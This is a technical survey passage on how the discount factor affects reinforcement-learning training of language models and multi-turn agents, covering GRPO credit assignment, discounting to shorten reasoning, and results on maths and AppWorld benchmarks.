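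The examples suggest that the horizon could matter in more than one way. In the image-guessing game, a longer episode increases the total penalty for repeating a mistake, but lowering the guidance discount wouldn't teach the agent to try another label. In CoinRun, the discount affects the incentive to rush. Reaching the coin 4.65 steps sooner raises its discounted value by 4.8% at $\gamma=0.99$, by 0.5% at 0.999 and not at all at 1. A lower discount might therefore encourage speed-running and widen the gap.

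That would be the opposite of what Amit and colleagues found for limited data from a single MDP, where a lower discount factor often reduced overfitting. Both effects could occur in the same game, and their relative size is unknown. A direct test would train the same agent with several discount factors, on 200 levels and on unlimited levels, and compare undiscounted scores on new levels. The scores of the agents trained on unlimited levels would show how much of any change came from learning the game better or worse in general.

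*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead examines whether a policy that can reach nearby goals also succeeds with more distant ones. It proves that such policies exist but predicts that practical algorithms will achieve this only in part. Partial success may extend an agent's range only slightly. If the ability carries over to one in ten of the harder goals, the paper's measure of total reach rises from 1 to just 1.125.

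## Training language models: discounting by token and by turn

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After the model has learned to imitate text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the MDP for this training. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward is usually zero until the end, when it might be 1 if a program confirms the final answer and 0 otherwise.

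The learner therefore has the exact transition probabilities, so the estimation errors that favoured short planning horizons in small random MDPs can't occur. It still has to learn which texts will earn the reward. In theory this is very hard, because no two token sequences lead to the same state, as in the binary tree that Kearns and colleagues used for their exponential lower bound, and there can be over 100,000 branches at each step instead of two. Training works because the model has already learned from existing text and gives correct answers a reasonable probability from the start.

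When the model runs a command or asks a user something, the reply adds text that the model didn't choose and often can't predict. The reply may also reveal only part of the state, such as a few rows of a database. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to define an action in such tasks: a single token, a whole response (one turn), or the whole interaction. The same conversation can then be an episode of 10,000 steps, 20 steps or one step.

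### Why the discount is usually 1

According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma=1$. An answer has a maximum length, so the total reward is finite without a discount, and its expected value is the probability of a correct answer.

The most common algorithm of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. Every token in an answer receives the same score, so a correct answer's $+1.73$ also reinforces a mistake that the model made early and later fixed. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing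 from the prompt.

Lowering $\gamma$ wouldn't identify the mistake. If each token's credit is the final reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every remaining token, a $\gamma$ below 1 gives later tokens more credit than earlier ones, whether or not they helped. Finding the useful steps requires an estimate of how likely the model is to succeed from each point. If a step raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, its credit should be 0.3, and this calculation works at $\gamma=1$. The uniform credit in GRPO comes more from the lack of these estimates than from the discount.

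### The unit of time

The same $\gamma$ discounts future rewards much more steeply when applied per token than per turn. In an episode of 20 turns with 500 tokens each, a final reward of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 at $\gamma=0.999$ per token, 0.37 at $\gamma=0.9999$ per token, and 0.36 at $\gamma=0.95$ per turn. A discount of 0.95 per turn is therefore almost the same as 0.9999 per token. Applying 0.95 to every token instead would give a discount horizon of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence.

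Tokens and turns can also have separate discounts. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount of 1 for tokens and 0.95 for turns, so an extra turn reduces the weight on later rewards, but a longer response by itself does not.

Turns aren't always the natural unit either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions but changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.007 at the start if we discount per action, and 0.90 if we discount per outside change. Less skilled agents can also take more steps, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a fixed discount per step weakens the signal most for them.

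### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Models that reason before answering can produce thousands of tokens, which takes time and money. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use a discount to make them more concise. An answer with $k$ reasoning tokens earns

$$\gamma^k\times(\text{1 if correct, 0 if wrong})+\text{formatting reward}.$$

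Only the reasoning tokens count towards $k$. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Their theory concerns discounts very close to 1. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful answers take $L$ steps on average, its discounted value is approximately

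$$p\left[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\right].$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the most accurate policy ranks first. Among equally accurate policies, the one with the shortest successful answers ranks first. This is Blackwell optimality again, applied to a finite set of policies, with answer length as the tie-breaker.

How close to 1 the discount has to be depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with 500 tokens and another is right 85% of the time with 300 tokens. The first has the higher discounted value only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9997. If the second policy's accuracy were 89.9%, the threshold would rise to about 0.999994. Ayoub and colleagues prove a general bound on the critical discount, but the gap between the bound and 1 shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of states grows, so the bound is no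 help in choosing $\gamma$ for text.

The experiments used GRPO to train four models, with and without a discount. The two smaller models were trained and tested on GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition problems). The two larger ones were trained on part of DeepScaleR, a separate maths dataset, and evaluated on four other tests. Lengths are in tokens.

| Test | Model | Length, $\gamma=1$ | Length, discounted | Accuracy, $\gamma=1$ | Accuracy, discounted |
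|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 125 | 109 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 491 | 385 | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 1,134 | 716 | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 737 | 582 | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 1,264 | 800 | 14.0% | 19.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 891 | 700 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
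| Minerva | Phi-4 | 554 | 318 | 28.5% | 29.9% |
| Minerva | Qwen2.5 14B | 522 | 437 | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 1,060 | 708 | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Olympiad | Qwen2.5 14B | 798 | 684 | 35.1% | 34.8% |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by 1.2 points for Phi-4 on Olympiad problems and by less than half a point in the other two.

These results are less surprising given how Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount. They tried several values, kept those whose accuracy on the training problems at least matched the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest answers. So the table shows that some discount shortens answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that a discount picked in advance would do the same. In a separate sweep with a smaller model, lower values of $\gamma$ reliably shortened the answers but could reduce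 accuracy.

The comparison can't show whether discounting saves training data either. Shorter answers contain fewer tokens, so Ayoub and colleagues adjusted the number of answers per prompt where necessary to train both methods on a similar number of tokens. This is reasonable for comparing the final models, but it can give the discounted method more attempts at each problem, which may account for some of its accuracy.

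The theory leaves out the way GRPO scales rewards. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly twice, once with 200 tokens and once with 300. At $\gamma=1$ both rewards are equal, so neither answer is reinforced over the other. At $\gamma=0.9999$ the rewards are 0.980 and 0.970, but GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which turns them into $+1$ and $-1$. A discount of 0.99999 would give almost the same scores. On problems the model always solves, standard GRPO therefore favours shorter answers almost as strongly when the discount is very close to 1 as when it is lower. Ayoub and colleagues penalise the policy for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, since otherwise it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. GRPO's scaling may be one reason why this penalty is needed.

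### Agents that act over many turns

A guessing game shows the discount at its most useful. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number is larger or smaller. With a generous turn limit, guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on always succeeds in the end, so at $\gamma=1$ it is as good as binary search. With lower discounts, the model used fewer turns and moved towards binary search. (Liu and colleagues put the optimum at $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ turns, but binary search sometimes gets lucky early and averages 4.9.)

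They argue that GRPO can't provide this incentive, because it treats the whole interaction as one action and so fixes $\gamma$ at 1. But GRPO can reward speed if the final reward is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, as Ayoub and colleagues do. Unmodified GRPO still can't give different credit to different turns of the same interaction.

Discounting did much worse in AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards any change in the share that passes. If the task is to move one alarm and switch off two others, each of the three changes earns a reward when it happens, while reading the list of alarms earns nothing.

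Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with this method on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others:

| Discount per turn | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| 0.95, only if every attempt succeeded | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

They explain the drop as a "length tax". An extra turn that changes nothing delays all later rewards by one step, so earlier turns receive 5% less credit from those rewards at $\gamma=0.95$. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn wasted time or was a check that prevented a mistake.

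They looked at groups in which every attempt at a task succeeded. At $\gamma=0.95$, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at $\gamma=1$, this fell to 5% to 16%. Agents trained with discounting also learned to take fewer turns. For the 9B model, the average on hard tasks fell from 31 turns to 24, and the success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

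But the preference for short successes explains only part of the loss. This preference acts alone in groups where every attempt succeeded, and the middle row of the table applies the discount only to those groups. Discounting them accounts for a bit less than half of the loss at 9B and about a third at 35B. The rest appears only when the discount also applies to groups with failed attempts. The losses also extended beyond tasks that need many turns, since at 9B the success rate on easy tasks fell by almost 7 points.

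Results from the guessing game and AppWorld probably differ because extra turns are more useful in AppWorld. In the guessing game, a slow search through 50 numbers wastes turns, whereas an AppWorld agent that skips checking the database may act on a wrong assumption. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer trajectories made agents more persistent, which helped when they had to recover from errors. On a simple task with the text editor vim, however, the agent trained at the 16K length setting took 23 rounds and succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 13 rounds and 5 successes at 8K.

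An agent may also take extra turns because of a problem that neither discounting nor a length penalty can fix. In one training run in *T1* (2026), a configuration error caused 98.3% of attempts to summarise the agent's full history to fail. The agent lost the record of what it had done and repeated work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

### Finer credit and the amount of data

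A lower $\gamma$ doesn't help a model that never succeeds, because a discounted reward of zero is still zero. This lack of success is the main obstacle in long tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with $n$ parts, each of which the model gets right with probability $p$. If only a fully correct attempt earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update shrinks like $p^{n/2}$, so the number of attempts needed for a clear signal grows roughly like $1/p^n$. At $p=0.8$, one attempt in 6 succeeds with 8 parts and one in 212 with 24 parts. At $p=0.99$, more than three-quarters of attempts succeed even with 24 parts, so the number of extra attempts a longer task needs depends heavily on how good the model already is at each part.

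This is compatible with *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which proves that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on every step, up to a polynomial factor in the horizon. The theorem assumes that the data covers the situations a good policy would encounter. A model that reaches the last part of a task once in 212 attempts produces little data about that part, and coverage gets exponentially worse as the task grows. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the same point about its own setting, where the theorem doesn't apply because coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon.

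Fu and colleagues tested partial credit on synthetic maths problems in which the shortest chain from the given facts to the answer has 8, 16 or 24 steps. A judge model compared each attempt with a reference solution and counted how many intermediate results the attempt reached. All the methods used 400 million training tokens.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
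| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial credit for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

This is the most direct evidence here on data needs, because the amount of training text is fixed while the length of the problem varies. On the shortest problems, crediting each segment separately did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer, but on longer problems it did much better. But the partial credit comes from reference solutions that aren't used when only the final answer is rewarded, so the gain reflects extra information as well as better use of the same attempts.

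In tasks with many turns, assigning credit more finely also tends to help more when episodes are longer. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), GRPO's success rate fell from 76.7% on short tasks to 53.5% on long ones, while the relative improvement from rewarding milestones grew from 26.2% to 73.6%. Part of that growth comes from the lower baseline on long tasks, which makes the same gain in points a larger relative improvement.

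*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps $\gamma=1$ and credits each action with the change in the estimated value of the situation. Compared with a baseline that spreads one score over the whole episode, success rose by 2.2 points in ALFWorld (household tasks), 2.4 in WebShop (online shopping) and 4.2 in ScienceWorld (science experiments), which the paper describes as the longest. But ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have the same limit of 50 turns, and the three environments differ in much more than length. The method produced a better agent, but it didn't reduce the amount of data needed. It used 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the baseline, because it replays parts of each episode to estimate the values.

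ProCredit offers a fairer comparison. With the same number of attempts, it beat a version of GRPO that gives each attempt the same total score as ProCredit does but spreads it evenly over the turns. At 4B, ProCredit's success rate was 71.5% and the GRPO version's was 65.4%. When Ma, Zhu and colleagues split the credit further by spreading each turn's reward over its tokens, the success rate at 4B fell to 63.2%, probably because the checks contain no information about which tokens mattered.

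Combining episode-level and step-level credit can work better than using either alone. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model reached 85.9% in ALFWorld with episode-level credit, 84.6% with step-level credit and 93.1% with an equal mix. Giving more weight to step-level credit after surprising responses raised this to 96.9%. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a training run, which biases all of them upward.

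### Regulariser or change of goal

If a designer cares only about correct answers, the evaluation discount is 1, and training at 0.9999 uses a lower guidance discount. In small random MDPs, this can act as a regulariser and improve the policy when data is scarce. The reasons to expect that benefit mostly don't apply to text generation. A model that only writes text has no transition estimates to overfit, and GRPO uses actual outcomes instead of bootstrapping, so a discount has no compounding value errors to reduce.

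The experiments give little support to the idea that a lower discount acts as a useful regulariser. ProCredit trained on only 90 tasks, few enough that a regulariser might help, but the lower discount reduced success on new tasks at every model size. The higher AMC and AIME scores in Ayoub and colleagues' study point the other way, suggesting that concise reasoning might generalise better. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5 points amounts to fewer than two problems. None of these studies varied the amount of data and the discount together, as Jiang and colleagues did when they found that the best discount rises with more data.

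If the designer also wants short answers, the discount is part of the goal and determines how much extra reasoning must improve accuracy to be worthwhile. At $\gamma=0.9999$, another 1,000 reasoning tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of a correct answer by about a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so the discount doesn't discourage a long and hopeless attempt, but a fixed penalty per token would.

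Another way to shorten the horizon is to limit the number of turns at first and raise the limit as the model improves. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this for agents that search for information, because early in training most additional turns only prolong attempts that are already failing. A fixed limit of 75 turns brought little benefit early in training. The short limit is temporary, so the agent eventually trains on the longer task and has no lasting incentive to stop early.
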